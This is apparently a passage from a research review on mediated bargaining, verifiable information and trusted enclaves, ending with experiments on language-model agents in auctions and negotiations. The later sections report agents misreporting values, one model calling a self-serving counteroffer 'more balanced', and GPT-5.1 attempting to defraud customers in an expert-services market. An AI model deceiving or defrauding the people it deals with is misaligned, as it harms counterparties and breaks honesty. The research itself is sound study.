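The mediator does not need to check facts in advance if they will later become public. de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, analyse agreements whose terms depend on facts that become verifiable by the time the parties carry them out. In their example, a laptop maker and a chip supplier negotiate over future profits. Only the supplier knows whether its new chip will be ready, and only the maker knows whether its other components will be new. Profits are $15 million if the chip and the other components are both new, $9 million if only the other components are new, and $12 million if the other components are old.

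One possible contract pays the supplier $4.5 million for a new chip and $3.5 million for an old one. If nobody could ever tell the chips apart, a supplier with an old chip would say it was new to get the extra $1 million. The honesty constraint doesn't apply here because the chip will be in the laptop, where it can be checked. De Clippel and colleagues point out that the constraint returns when the information never becomes public. The parties could then still agree on a flat $4 million, which gives the supplier no reason to lie but doesn't reward it for the better chip.

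A buyer and a seller can do something similar by tying part of the price to later results, such as the revenue from a patent. That part then depends on recorded results instead of a reported forecast, but the buyer usually keeps the records and may be able to shift revenue elsewhere.

### What a program can check

Proof often works in only one direction. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, a pianist can prove that she plays by performing a sonata, but someone who can't play has no way to prove that they can't. A mediator needs proof that blocks the lies a party would want to tell. A seller wants to exaggerate its cost, and a signed rival bid of 0.5 proves that the good is worth at least 0.5 to it. A seller without such a bid can't offer that proof. A buyer wants to understate its value, but a nearly empty bank account proves little, since the buyer may have money elsewhere.

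| Input | What the program can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Funds | A statement signed by the bank | Whether there are other accounts |
| Rival offer | A signed bid | Whether a friend made it as a favour |
| Software or an AI model | The code, and its results in tests run inside the enclave | Whether the owner will use that version |
| Least a party would accept | Only evidence about parts of it, such as rival offers | The rest of the party's reasons |
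| Plans | What the party has written down | Whether it wrote them for the mediator, and whether it will change its mind |

The *Overcoming Bias* blog post *What Info Is Verifiable?* argues that verifiability seems to be a social construct. A bank statement counts as proof because people accept the bank's word, so new institutions or technology can make widely available information verifiable. Enclaves help with the technology, because a program inside one can examine a whole archive without passing it on. But the least a party would accept is often a judgement that nobody has recorded.

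### Reading an AI agent's instructions

When an AI agent negotiates for a buyer, somebody records the buyer's judgement of value, because the agent needs a limit to work with. An enclave might seem able to learn the buyer's true value by reading the agent's instructions. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a suitable secure box, in which copies of the agents read each other's full code but cannot act outside the box. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other agent has chosen not to disclose, the box deletes everything inside it.

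But the buyer writes the instructions, knowing that the program will read them. A buyer with a value of 0.6 can write 0.483, the number it would have reported under the midpoint rule. The program reads the file without error and confirms that the agent is following it, but the number is still false, because the buyer now misreports instead of the agent.

When the mediator reads the file, one layer of bargaining disappears, because an agent told to open at 0.4 and go up to 0.6 can no longer hide the 0.6. A buyer who expects this will write a lower limit, which then binds the agent, much like the budget cap in the sale of an invention.

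False instructions hurt a company if they also govern its agent's other work. A company that tells its purchasing agent never to pay more than 0.483 will lose good deals with other sellers too. It can avoid this by giving the agent in the enclave a separate file, since attestation shows which file that agent is using but not which files the company's other agents use. A program could instead require older documents, such as a board paper that valued the purchase before the negotiation began. These are harder to falsify afterwards, but companies that expect mediators to read their board papers have a reason to write lower values in them.

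The mediator is more useful when the private information is about the agent itself, such as how it will respond to a threat or whether it will keep a promise. The agent's code and model weights largely determine these behaviors, so another agent can test them by running the copy held by the mediator. The buyer's value can't be tested this way, because the agent knows it only from what the buyer says.

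## Mediators who can only recommend: results from models of conflict

A mediator between two governments usually can't verify their reports or enforce a settlement, so either side can lie to it or ignore its proposal and fight. The mediator can only control what each side learns about the other. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) work out how much that control can achieve. Mediation of this kind is common, and they cite a count in which third parties mediated 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46% of those from 1990 onwards.

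### The dispute

Two countries contest a resource worth 1. Each is independently strong with probability *q* and weak otherwise, and only the country itself knows which. War shrinks the resource to θ. Two equally matched countries each expect half of what is left, and a strong country that fights a weak one expects a larger share, *p*.

Suppose *q* = 1/2, θ = 0.7 and *p* = 1, so a strong country takes everything from a weak one. In a war, a strong country gets 0.7 against a weak opponent and 0.35 against a strong one. A weak country gets 0 against a strong opponent and 0.35 against a weak one.

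War always destroys 0.3, so some split would leave both sides better off than war would. But a strong country that knows nothing about its opponent expects 0.525 from war and turns down an equal split. If the countries exchange no information, the most peaceful equilibrium gives one of them 0.7 and the other 0.3. The second country accepts only if it is weak, so half of all disputes end in war.

### How the best mediator works

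Each country privately tells the mediator whether it is strong or weak, and the mediator proposes a split or withdraws. If the mediator withdraws or either country rejects the proposal, the countries go to war. With these numbers, the best rule is as follows.

| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 0.5 each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.7 for the strong country and 0.3 for the weak one with probability 5/8, otherwise 0.5 each |
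| Both strong | Proposes 0.5 each with probability 1/2, otherwise withdraws |

If both countries report honestly and accept every proposal, war happens only when both are strong and the mediator withdraws. Both are strong in a quarter of disputes, and the mediator withdraws in half of those, so 12.5% of disputes end in war.

The withdrawals keep weak countries honest. A weak country that admits its weakness gets 0.5 from a weak opponent and an average of 0.375 from a strong one, for an overall average of 0.4375. If it claims to be strong, it gets an average of 0.625 from a weak opponent. Against a strong one, it gets 0.5 half the time and loses a war the other half. Its overall average is still 0.4375, so it gains nothing by lying.

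The concealment keeps strong countries willing to settle. A strong country that receives an offer of 0.5 can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. By Bayes' rule, the opponent is strong with probability 4/7 and weak with probability 3/7, so war would bring

4/7 × 0.35 + 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.5,

which is no better than the offer. If the strong country knew that its opponent was weak, it would refuse 0.5 and fight for 0.7. This rule therefore meets both the honesty constraint and the obedience constraint, which makes the outcome a communication equilibrium.

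### Why an arbitrator does no better

An arbitrator, unlike a mediator, can force the parties to accept a settlement once they have agreed to take part. Hörner and colleagues prove that an arbitrator still prevents no more wars than a mediator does.

Let *b* be the average share that a strong country gets from a weak opponent, and *x* the probability that two strong countries settle. Assume that nobody fights a weak country, which is optimal here. A weak country reports honestly only if

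1/2 + (1 − *b*) ≥ *b* + *x*/2, or *x* ≤ 3 − 4*b*.

A strong country gets *b* from a weak opponent and an average of 0.35 + 0.15*x* from a strong one. It takes part only if this is at least as good as war:

*b* + 0.35 + 0.15*x* ≥ 0.7 + 0.35, or *b* ≥ 0.7 − 0.15*x*.

Together, the two conditions give *x* ≤ 1/2. They apply to an arbitrator as well as a mediator, since neither can see a country's private information or force it to take part. With either one, two strong countries must therefore fight at least half the time.

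The arbitrator reaches this limit by giving a strong country exactly 0.625 whenever its opponent is weak. A mediator can't do that, because the strong country would realise its opponent was weak and attack. But the mediator can offer 0.7 five times out of eight and 0.5 otherwise, which averages 0.625. Each type of country expects the same payoff as under arbitration.

### Why direct talk does worse

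If the countries talk to each other directly, a weak country that admits its weakness reveals to a strong opponent that war would yield the opponent 0.7. The strong country then never accepts less, so *b* is at least 0.7, and the honesty condition gives *x* ≤ 3 − 2.8 = 0.2. At least four in five pairs of strong countries must now fight so that weak countries have no incentive to lie.

| | Disputes that end in war | Strong country expects | Weak country expects |
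|---|---|---|---|
| Direct talk | 20% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Best mediator | 12.5% | 0.525 | 0.4375 |
| Best arbitrator | 12.5% | 0.525 | 0.4375 |

So the mediator's advantage comes from confidentiality. A weak country loses less by admitting its weakness to a mediator that will sometimes hide it.

In the table, a strong country does slightly better with direct talk, so a country that already knows it is strong may resist mediation. A country that asks for a mediator may therefore look weak to its opponent. Miller and Gertner wanted courts to provide settlement escrows by default for a similar reason.

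The 20% figure applies to a single exchange of messages followed by a public lottery that decides whether the talks succeed. Hörner and colleagues show that the comparison holds when countries sometimes lie at random. They have not proved that longer conversations could never match the mediator, but they found no improvement in simulations with two rounds.

#### When concealment matters

In this example, the mediator beats direct talk when *q* is between 0.4 and about 0.57. Above that range, strong opponents are so common that even a strong country accepts an equal split without any talk. Below it, a strong country's opponent is usually weak, and the mediator can't persuade the strong country to accept 0.5. The best mediator then reveals everything, and direct talk does just as well.

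War can also become more common when there are fewer strong countries. When *q* is 1/3, a weak country is more tempted to claim strength, because its opponent is probably weak and will concede. To deter this, the mediator must withdraw from every dispute in which both countries claim strength and from a quarter of those in which only one does. War then follows in 22% of disputes.

When war is more destructive, the mediator does better than direct talk whenever an equal split alone would fail, and it has to hide information from weak countries as well as strong ones. Suppose war shrinks the resource to 0.6 and a strong country poses as weak. If the mediator offered it 0.5, the country would know its opponent was weak and attack for 0.6. If the mediator offered it 0.4, the country would know its opponent was strong and accept, because war would bring only 0.3. So the mediator sometimes proposes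 0.6 and 0.4 to two weak countries, which leads the strong country to accept 0.4 against some weak opponents it would have done better to attack.

### The threat to withdraw

The best mediator sometimes has to abandon talks that could succeed. When it withdraws after two claims of strength, each country knows that the other is strong. An equal split would give each 0.5, compared with 0.35 from war. A mediator who cares only about saving lives would propose that split, but if it always did so, every weak country would claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator who cannot commit to withdraw may do no better than direct talk.

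An enclave could make this commitment more easily than a diplomat, because the parties can verify, before they report, that the program will sometimes stop. But it cannot prevent them from contacting each other afterwards. In the model, both countries take withdrawal as a signal to fight, and each fights because it expects the other to. If they instead settled for 0.5 whenever the program stopped, a weak country would expect 0.5625 from claiming to be strong and only 0.4375 from reporting honestly.

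### When the secret is a party's own cost of fighting

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, reach the opposite conclusion about a very similar dispute. In their model, both countries know how likely each is to win, but neither knows what war would cost the other, whether in money, lives or political resolve.

In one example, Country 1 proposes a split and Country 2 accepts or fights. Suppose Country 1 would win a war with probability 0.4 at a cost of 0.1, and Country 2's cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. A low-cost Country 2 accepts a share of 0.5 or more, and a high-cost one accepts as little as 0.1. If Country 1 offers 0.5, it keeps 0.5 for certain. If it offers 0.1, it keeps 0.9 half the time and gets 0.3 from war the other half, for an average of 0.6. So it offers 0.1, and half of all disputes end in war.

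A mediator can't improve on this, even by hiding information. A high-cost Country 2 wants the offer of 0.5 and will make whatever report leads to it most often. The mediator must therefore recommend 0.5 at least as often when Country 2's cost is high as when it is low. Country 1 can work this out, so even after a recommendation of 0.5 it thinks a high cost is at least as likely as a low one, and it offers 0.1.

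Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for any bargaining procedure in which the costs of war are the only secrets and either side can reject the final settlement and fight. The mediator may have any bias and hold any number of private meetings, but it learns only what the parties tell it. Under these conditions, it can bring about exactly the outcomes that the parties could reach by talking directly.

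The proof shows how two parties can imitate any mediator.

1. Each announces its cost and a random number between 0 and 1.
2. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. The result is random as long as either of them chose at random, so neither can rig it.
3. They use the result to pick one of the outcomes that the mediator might have recommended for those costs.
4. If either side then departs from that outcome, both reject the settlement and fight.

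This works because a country's payoff from war depends only on its own cost, so learning the other side's cost gives it no new reason to reject a settlement. In Hörner and colleagues' model, a strong country that hears the other side announce "I am weak" expects 0.7 from war instead of 0.525, so it has more reason to reject a settlement. A confidential mediator is useful in that model because one party's secret affects how well the other would do by refusing.

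A sale resembles Fey and Ramsay's case, since the seller's cost does not affect what the good is worth to the buyer. Fey and Ramsay cite a similar result by Matthews and Postlewaite for a buyer and a seller who submit sealed bids. The right to reject the final settlement also matters. In Dai and Merotto's model of price competition, a firm's secret concerned only its own demand, yet a mediator could achieve what public talk could not. One difference is that no firm there could cancel the outcome after seeing it.

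The evidence from real disputes is limited. The empirical part of *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* covers efforts to manage disputes between 1937 and 1985, and finds that mediators who only passed on information from the parties had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. Fey and Ramsay's theorem predicts this, but the finding doesn't show that all the secrets were about costs. If some were about strength, the mediators may not have concealed information and withdrawn as the best rule requires.

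### One informed party, and bargaining that continues

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) note in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* that Goltsman and colleagues (2009) study the same questions when only one side has private information. Concealment can help in that setting as well. Suppose a department head knows whether a project needs $1 million or nothing, each equally likely. Head office wants to give exactly what the project needs, the department head wants $0.6 million more, and each side's loss is the square of the difference between the budget and the amount that side wants. A single open statement then conveys nothing, because the department head would always ask for the million, and head office gives $0.5 million regardless.

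A mediator can add noise. When the department head reports a need of $1 million, the mediator passes this on three times out of four and otherwise says "nothing needed". When head office hears "nothing needed", there is a 20% chance that the project needs the million, so it gives $0.2 million. A department head whose project needs nothing would like $0.6 million, so they are equally unhappy with $0.2 million and $1 million and have no reason to lie. Head office's average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.10.

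Casella and colleagues, citing a survey by Fanning (2019) on mediation in bargaining over time, say that a mediator's usefulness also depends on whether the parties continue to bargain afterwards. If they do, they can learn something from the mediator's silence. Suppose the mediator proposes a compromise only when both sides have secretly agreed to one. A flexible party that agreed but hears nothing learns that its opponent refused, and may give in at once, which rewards the refusal. The mediator could make this inference less certain by sometimes staying silent even when both have agreed, but this would cause some delay.

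Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024), in *Shuttle Diplomacy*, find a clearer advantage for repeated private meetings. In their model, the mediator also helps each party gradually discover what a settlement is worth to it. Repeated meetings always allow an efficient settlement, while a one-off procedure does not. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the parties start out unsure of their own values, as did the result for agreements signed early.

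### A sale in which only the seller knows the quality

A buyer's willingness to pay for a used car or a company depends on facts the seller knows. In *Optimal Mediation Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, Fan, Shen and colleagues study a mediator in such a market. The seller privately knows the quality of the good, which also determines its cost, and the buyer privately knows how much it cares about quality. The mediator can meet each side privately over many rounds and charge fees. It then recommends whether to trade, and each side decides for itself.

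They prove that no informative rule can meet both the honesty and obedience constraints. If both sides report honestly and follow the advice, the mediator must either always recommend trade or never do so. They first show that honesty and obedience force the seller's payment to be the same whatever it reports. If the rule is informative, the buyer's payment must then be constant too, and a constant payment cannot keep the buyer both honest and obedient. The first step suggests the problem, since a seller whose payment never changes earns nothing extra by admitting that its good is poor.

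The result does not hold if the seller's cost does not depend on quality, or if the mediator can veto the sale. A mediator with a veto can give useful advice, but its most profitable rule allows only goods below a certain quality to be sold. Sellers of high-quality goods earn less and may stay away. An enclave has such a veto if it holds a digital good, but not if it only advises on the sale of a used car. In the sale of an invention, the buyer's agent avoids the problem by inspecting the idea.

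### Arming before the dispute

Countries may arm more if they expect talks to spare them a war. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models this decision by having each country secretly choose, before any mediator arrives, whether to become strong at a fixed cost. Direct talks lower the chance of war in any given dispute, but they also make arming less risky, so more countries arm. When the cost of arming is neither very low nor very high, the overall chance of war is higher than without talks.

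The best mediator lowers both arming and the chance of war, although its rule is designed only to settle disputes that have already begun. To keep weak countries honest, it minimizes the reward for claiming to be strong, which also lowers the reward for actually becoming strong.

In the worked case, a strong country's expected payoff is 0.14 higher than a weak one's under direct talks, but only 0.0875 higher under the best mediator. If arming costs 0.1 and half of all opponents are strong, arming is worthwhile before direct talks but not before mediation. Some arming and some war remain even with the mediator. Since arming is secret, countries that were sure of peace would not spend money on it, and none would be strong.

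### Testing the best mediator in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested Hörner and colleagues' model with 144 subjects at Columbia University, in 12 sessions of 12. Randomly matched pairs divided 100 points, or 70 if they ended in conflict. In conflict, a strong player took all 70 against a weak one, and players of equal strength got 35 each. The probability of being strong was 1/2 in half of the sessions and 1/3 in the others.

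Every subject played 20 rounds with direct talk and 20 with a computer mediator. In both, players could claim to be strong or weak, or stay silent. Under direct talk, they messaged each other, and then each demanded 30, 50 or 70 points or walked out. The computer ran the best rule for that session, which stayed on a screen everyone could see. In further rounds, other subjects played the mediator.

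| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Theory, best mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admit weakness, *q* = 1/2 | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Weak players who admit weakness, *q* = 1/3 | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Peace, *q* = 1/2 | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Peace, *q* = 1/3 | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

Weak players were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to the computer mediator as to an opponent, but peace was no more frequent with the mediator. Direct talk produced roughly as much peace as theory predicted. For *q* = 1/2, the equilibria that Casella and colleagues computed for the laboratory version, which had no public lottery, gave peace 59% of the time. The computer mediator produced less peace than predicted, and they offer three explanations.

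Even when the mediator's rule is fixed and known to everyone, there are equilibria with any frequency of peace from zero to the theoretical best. The players had no way to agree on the best equilibrium.

Concealment is also fragile. Under the best rule, a strong player who receives an offer of 50 is exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting. If one weak player in ten falsely claims to be strong, the chance that the opponent is weak rises slightly, and fighting brings an average of 50.3 points. In equilibrium, strong players then reject every offer of 50. Even if everyone else remained honest, this would cut the rate of peace from 87.5% to about 56%. The subjects did not reject every such offer, but in the sessions with *q* = 1/2, strong players who had reported honestly still rejected more than a third of them.

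The remaining explanation is that players lose little by making mistakes, even when those mistakes cause conflict. In the sessions with *q* = 1/2, 93% of strong players and 64% of weak ones lost less than 5% of the maximum possible payoff by not choosing their best response. Random play would have left fewer than one in ten weak players with losses that small, so the players were not choosing at random. The model suggests why strong players had so little at stake. The best mediator gives them 52.5 points on average, exactly what they expect from fighting.

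The human mediators withdrew too rarely. They earned 40 points for withdrawing, 60 if both players accepted their proposal and 20 if either rejected it. When both players claimed to be strong, the mediators withdrew about 35% of the time if *q* was 1/2 and 50% if it was 1/3, while the best rule requires 50% and 100%. Players could not know in advance what a given mediator would do, so the threat of withdrawal could hardly deter lies.

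These results also give less reason to hope that mediation will discourage arming, because in the range where the best mediator conceals information, this benefit depends on the same fragile offers. The designer could choose a more robust rule. For *q* = 1/2, a mediator that reveals every report can in theory achieve peace 80% of the time. A strong player offered 50 then knows that its opponent also claimed to be strong, and is better off accepting as long as at least a quarter of weak players are honest.

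But even with *q* = 1/3, where the best rule conceals nothing, peace fell far short of the 78% that theory allows. The computer refused to mediate 228 times in those sessions, and would have done so only 107 times if every weak player had been honest. In an experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim that Casella and colleagues cite, only one side had private information, and mediation made people more truthful and moderately improved their payoffs.

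## Whether people and AI agents misreport in practice

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that parties lie whenever they gain from it and otherwise tell the truth, but people do not always behave this way. In the conflict experiment with a computer mediator, roughly four in ten weak players hid their weakness, although under the mediator's rule they gained nothing by it if everyone else was honest. Departing from the theorem's assumption could make more agreements possible only if people told the truth when they would gain by lying.

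### Traders who never lie

*Bilateral Trading with Naive Traders* (Saran, 2011) shows that efficient trade can become possible when enough traders always report truthfully. The uniform example gives an idea of how many. Suppose a fraction *h* of buyers and of sellers answer every question truthfully, even when lying would earn them more, and the rest say whatever earns them the most. The program asks each party for its number and includes a box to tick that reads "I would lie if it paid". Honest parties leave the box empty because the statement is false for them.

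An honest buyer pays the value it reported, and an honest seller receives its reported cost. A buyer who ticks the box pays the seller's cost, and a seller who ticks it receives the buyer's value. The payments for those who tick the box come from the proof of the theorem, and nobody gains by misreporting under them. A strategic buyer could pose as an honest one and report half its value, but it would earn *v*²/4, less than the *v*²/2 it would earn by ticking the box.

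When two honest parties trade, the program keeps the whole gain. When two strategic parties trade, it pays out the same amount of its own money. When an honest party trades with a strategic one, it breaks even. If *h* is the share of traders who are honest, the budget therefore balances when *h*² is at least (1 − *h*)², that is, when at least half of the traders are honest. No efficient rule can balance the budget with fewer, since strategic parties must still expect as much as before and honest ones cannot be left with a loss.

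This solution makes honest traders subsidize strategic ones. At *h* = 1/2, honest traders gain nothing, while strategic traders gain an average of 1/6. At *h* = 3/4, the program has money left over, but if it returns the surplus in equal shares, an honest trader still expects to gain only 0.042 and a strategic one 0.208. A principal who can choose will use a strategic agent rather than an honest one, so the share of honest traders will fall. The result therefore holds only if traders cannot give up their honesty.

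A milder assumption is that anyone might lie but dislikes doing so. Under the midpoint rule, a buyer facing an honest seller gains at most *v*²/12 by lying, which is never more than 1/12. If any lie, however small, causes the liar discomfort at least as great as the gain, everyone reports truthfully and the midpoint rule achieves all the gains from trade. If one unit is a million dollars, the parties most tempted to lie would have to value avoiding that discomfort at about $83,000.

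### People who talk before they bid

Laboratory subjects who cannot talk to each other shade their sealed offers roughly as the linear equilibrium predicts. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002), pairs talked before submitting their offers and completed more of the worthwhile deals than the theory allows. Many pairs agreed on a price while talking, and both sides then submitted it.

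In theory, letting a buyer and seller talk before they bid cannot get them past the incentive limit, because the revelation principle also covers conversation. Suppose a buyer with a value of 0.6 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 agree on 0.5 and both submit it. They trade, although they would not in the linear equilibrium. But to find a price that suits both, each has to reveal something true, and a buyer with a value of 0.9 could have said the same things as the 0.6 buyer and kept more of the gain. The extra deals must therefore come from people who told the truth when a lie would have earned them more.

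A mediator that accepts only a number removes the conversation that seems to have made these people honest. A language model in an enclave could hold a conversation, though people may be less reluctant to mislead a program.

This kind of honesty may also decline with experience. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study by Backus and colleagues (2020) of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which experienced bargainers captured more of the gains and patient buyers paid less.

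### Language models under rules that reward honesty

Several experiments ask language models for private information under rules that make the truth the best answer. They show whether a model recognises this, but not whether it would tell the truth when lying would benefit it.

Some of these rules match applicants to places. In deferred acceptance, applicants rank the places and a program applies on their behalf to their first choices. Each school or employer provisionally keeps its favourite applicant, and the program sends the rejected ones to their next choice. No applicant can gain from a false ranking, yet only 45% to 55% of people reported truthfully in an experiment by Cerrone and colleagues. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, gave similar tasks to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five applicants, five places and 100 trials per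 setting. Both models reported truthfully substantially more often than people did.

The models were also more truthful than people under an "efficiency-adjusted" version of the rule, which some applicants can exploit by lying. This is the closest the matching results come to testing the honesty constraint, but the evidence is weak. Only two of the five sets of preferences allowed anyone to gain by lying, and Hoshino and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off, so it may never have looked for a useful lie. The models' honesty also did not follow the incentives closely. They were not always more truthful under top trading cycles, a rule under which telling the truth is always best, than under the efficiency-adjusted rule.

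Second-price auctions, where bidders do best by bidding their true value, offer a simpler test. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports 30 auctions for each model, with three agents whose values were, for example, 40, 65 and 90. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bid was exactly 90 once and otherwise ranged from 75 to 100. The agent with the highest value won every auction with both models, so checking only the outcomes would have missed this difference. A first run understated Llama 4 Scout's honesty because the software recorded the first number in each reply as the bid, even when that number only labeled a step in the model's reasoning.

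*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compared a sealed second-price auction with one in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. The two auctions have the same outcome if everyone plays well, but in the second a bidder only has to decide at each price whether to stay. Bidders' values ranged from $0 to $49. The table gives the average difference between bid and value.

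| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

People usually bid too much in sealed second-price auctions, whereas these models bid too little. In the short plans they wrote before bidding, the models most often proposed bidding just below their value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but in a second-price auction it only makes the bidder more likely to lose.

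The average size of the error fell from $3.20 to $1.95 when the prompt pointed out that a bid determines whether the agent wins and not what it pays, and to $1.29 when the prompt laid out the possible outcomes. Asking the models to think about their opponents' bids made them bid less accurately. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose older models that still make mistakes, and they found that more capable ones were already close to truthful. The two improvements narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for all twenty prompts the researchers tried.

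Habitual shading would reduce the gains from a sale. The program that makes honesty optimal trades only when the reported value exceeds the reported cost by at least 1/4. If the agents on both sides still shade their reports by GPT-4o's average error, about 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1, they trade only when the true gap is at least 0.385. The expected gain then falls by a fifth, from 0.141 to about 0.112, and neither side benefits from the misreporting. The published rule should therefore come with a plain explanation of why honesty is safe.

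### Language models when misreporting pays

An agent that states its true limit in an ordinary negotiation gives money away. Bergemann and colleagues had five models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) bargain with one another over 600 products, each as both buyer and seller. Each agent had a private limit, and bargaining lasted up to ten rounds. There was no mediator and nobody asked the agents for their limits, so the experiment measured shading in open offers.

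The most successful model opened far above cost, conceded gradually, and got the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of agreement. Under a sealed rule, a party that asks for too much loses the deal because it has no chance to concede. The system prompt recommended aggressive opening offers, so the models did not invent this strategy. They rarely broke their limits. When no worthwhile deal existed, sellers accepted a loss in 0% (o3) to 2.3% (GPT-4.1) of negotiations.

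Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and 14B. Training on examples of negotiation roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but made them reach fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against a fixed opponent restored the number of deals but reduced the models' share. The reward did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad offer, so the models learned to make deals.

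Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and instructed every agent to maximise its own gain. In one setting, which closely resembles the midpoint rule, three buyers and three sellers each submit one sealed price. A program pairs the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each compatible pair trades at the midpoint. Because the agents choose their own prices and can gain by shading them, this setting tests whether they misreport.

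The agents shaded their reports more when they had more information. In one version they knew their own number and how the buyers and sellers ranked, and in another they knew everyone's exact number.

| Model | Share of possible gains, rankings known | Share of possible gains, all numbers known |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
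| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

When both sides knew all the numbers, sellers asked for prices further above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine. Each side could see how much the other could give up, and both tried to take it. Confidentiality therefore protected deals here, which the theory of a single two-party sale does not predict.

The high figures in the middle column do not show that agents beat the theoretical limit of 84%. With three traders on each side, each has less influence on the price. Erdogan and colleagues also selected the 30 markets and did not tell the agents how values were distributed, so an agent could not have worked out how much to shade its reported value.

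When a buyer and a seller bargained alone, agents that knew both numbers divided the gains very unequally. With only one offer and one answer allowed, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gains when they made the offer and 0.4% when they answered one. People in similar experiments often refuse offers they consider unfair. The agents also made misleading claims. In a separate trading game, GPT-5.1 called a counteroffer "more balanced" even though it raised GPT-5.1's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they reached a fairer deal.

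Erlei and Meub's *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) used GPT-5.1 as both sellers and customers in a market for expert services, such as repairs. The seller knows whether the customer has a big or a small problem, while the customer learns only whether the problem is solved. The seller can therefore sell a cheap repair that won't work or charge for an expensive one that it didn't do. When given no particular goal, or told to pursue its own interest, the model tried to defraud customers whenever it could. When told to care about equal payoffs or a large total payoff, it almost never did. Fraud was more polarised among the models than among people in the paper's comparison with human data.

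### A mediator that already knows the values

Erdogan and colleagues also tested a mediator, in a game where two agents hold different goods and each prefers what the other has. A third copy of the same model proposes an exchange that maximises the total gain, and each agent privately accepts or rejects it. When the mediator had the exact values, the four models tested came close to the maximum possible gain. When it had only rankings or no information, the agents did better by negotiating directly.

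The experimenters gave the mediator the agents' values, so no agent could lie, and the experiment did not test the honesty constraint. An example with values from their markets shows what could change if the mediator had to ask the agents instead. Suppose agent A holds four units of X, worth 45 each to it, and wants Y, worth 55 each. Agent B holds four units of Y, worth 5 each to it, and wants X, worth 95 each. The best exchange swaps all eight units, so A gains 40 and B gains 360.

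If the mediator has to ask the parties for their values, A can claim that X is worth 60 to it and Y only 40. The full exchange would then appear to leave A worse off, so the mediator has to offer A better terms. The best exchange that A would seem willing to accept is two units of X for four of Y. A's true gain rises from 40 to 130, B's falls to 170, and the total falls from 400 to 300. The mediator's good results with exact values therefore show what a mediator could achieve with verified inputs.

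### Whether agents recognise the enclave

An agent that doesn't trust the enclave may withhold information it could safely disclose. In Bottazzi and Park's experiment with simulated attestations, a valid attestation had a small effect on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Adding a valid attestation to the claim of security raised the disclosure score from 0.24 to 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but lowered it from 0.57 to 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.53 for GPT-4o. GPT-5.2's score hardly changed. All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation than after the claim alone. The most likely explanation is that the models treat a failed check as a warning, and that some also become suspicious when a check succeeds.

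Bottazzi and Park had first tried the idea in the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances and can betray one another. They expected protected negotiations to produce more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly than with ordinary negotiations. Bottazzi and Park attribute this to distrust of the enclave, but the models may also have used the secrecy for their own advantage.

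Neither experiment had agents report a private value. The sellers' agents chose how much of an invention to describe, and staying silent protected them from theft. In a single sealed sale, secrecy does not change the best report, so an agent that reasons well would report the same value whether the attestation was valid, failed or missing.

### Honest agents or winning agents

Developers train many assistants to be honest, but businesses want agents that get them good terms. If honesty training carries over to negotiation, agents may act like Saran's honest traders and make efficient trade possible. If agents instead learn to get the best terms for their principals, they may find profitable lies more reliably than people do, and they may lack the reluctance to lie that seems to have helped the pairs who talked.

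The evidence for honest agents comes mostly from rules under which honesty was the best choice, or from models that may not have looked for a better one. When agents could gain by misreporting, they usually shaded their reports, and GPT-5.1 aimed to defraud customers even when not told to be selfish. Bergemann and colleagues cite Green and Plunkett (2022), whose agents, trained on eBay data, did better than people by making more aggressive opening offers and bargaining for longer. It is therefore safer to design a mediator on the assumption that agents will misreport when they can gain from it. The results with changed goals suggest that honesty depends on instructions and training as much as on a model's ability.

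Even an honest agent passes on whatever limit its principal gives it, true or false. Principals also have a reason to replace honest agents, because under the midpoint rule a truthful seller expects to gain less than half as much from a buyer who shades as from an honest one.

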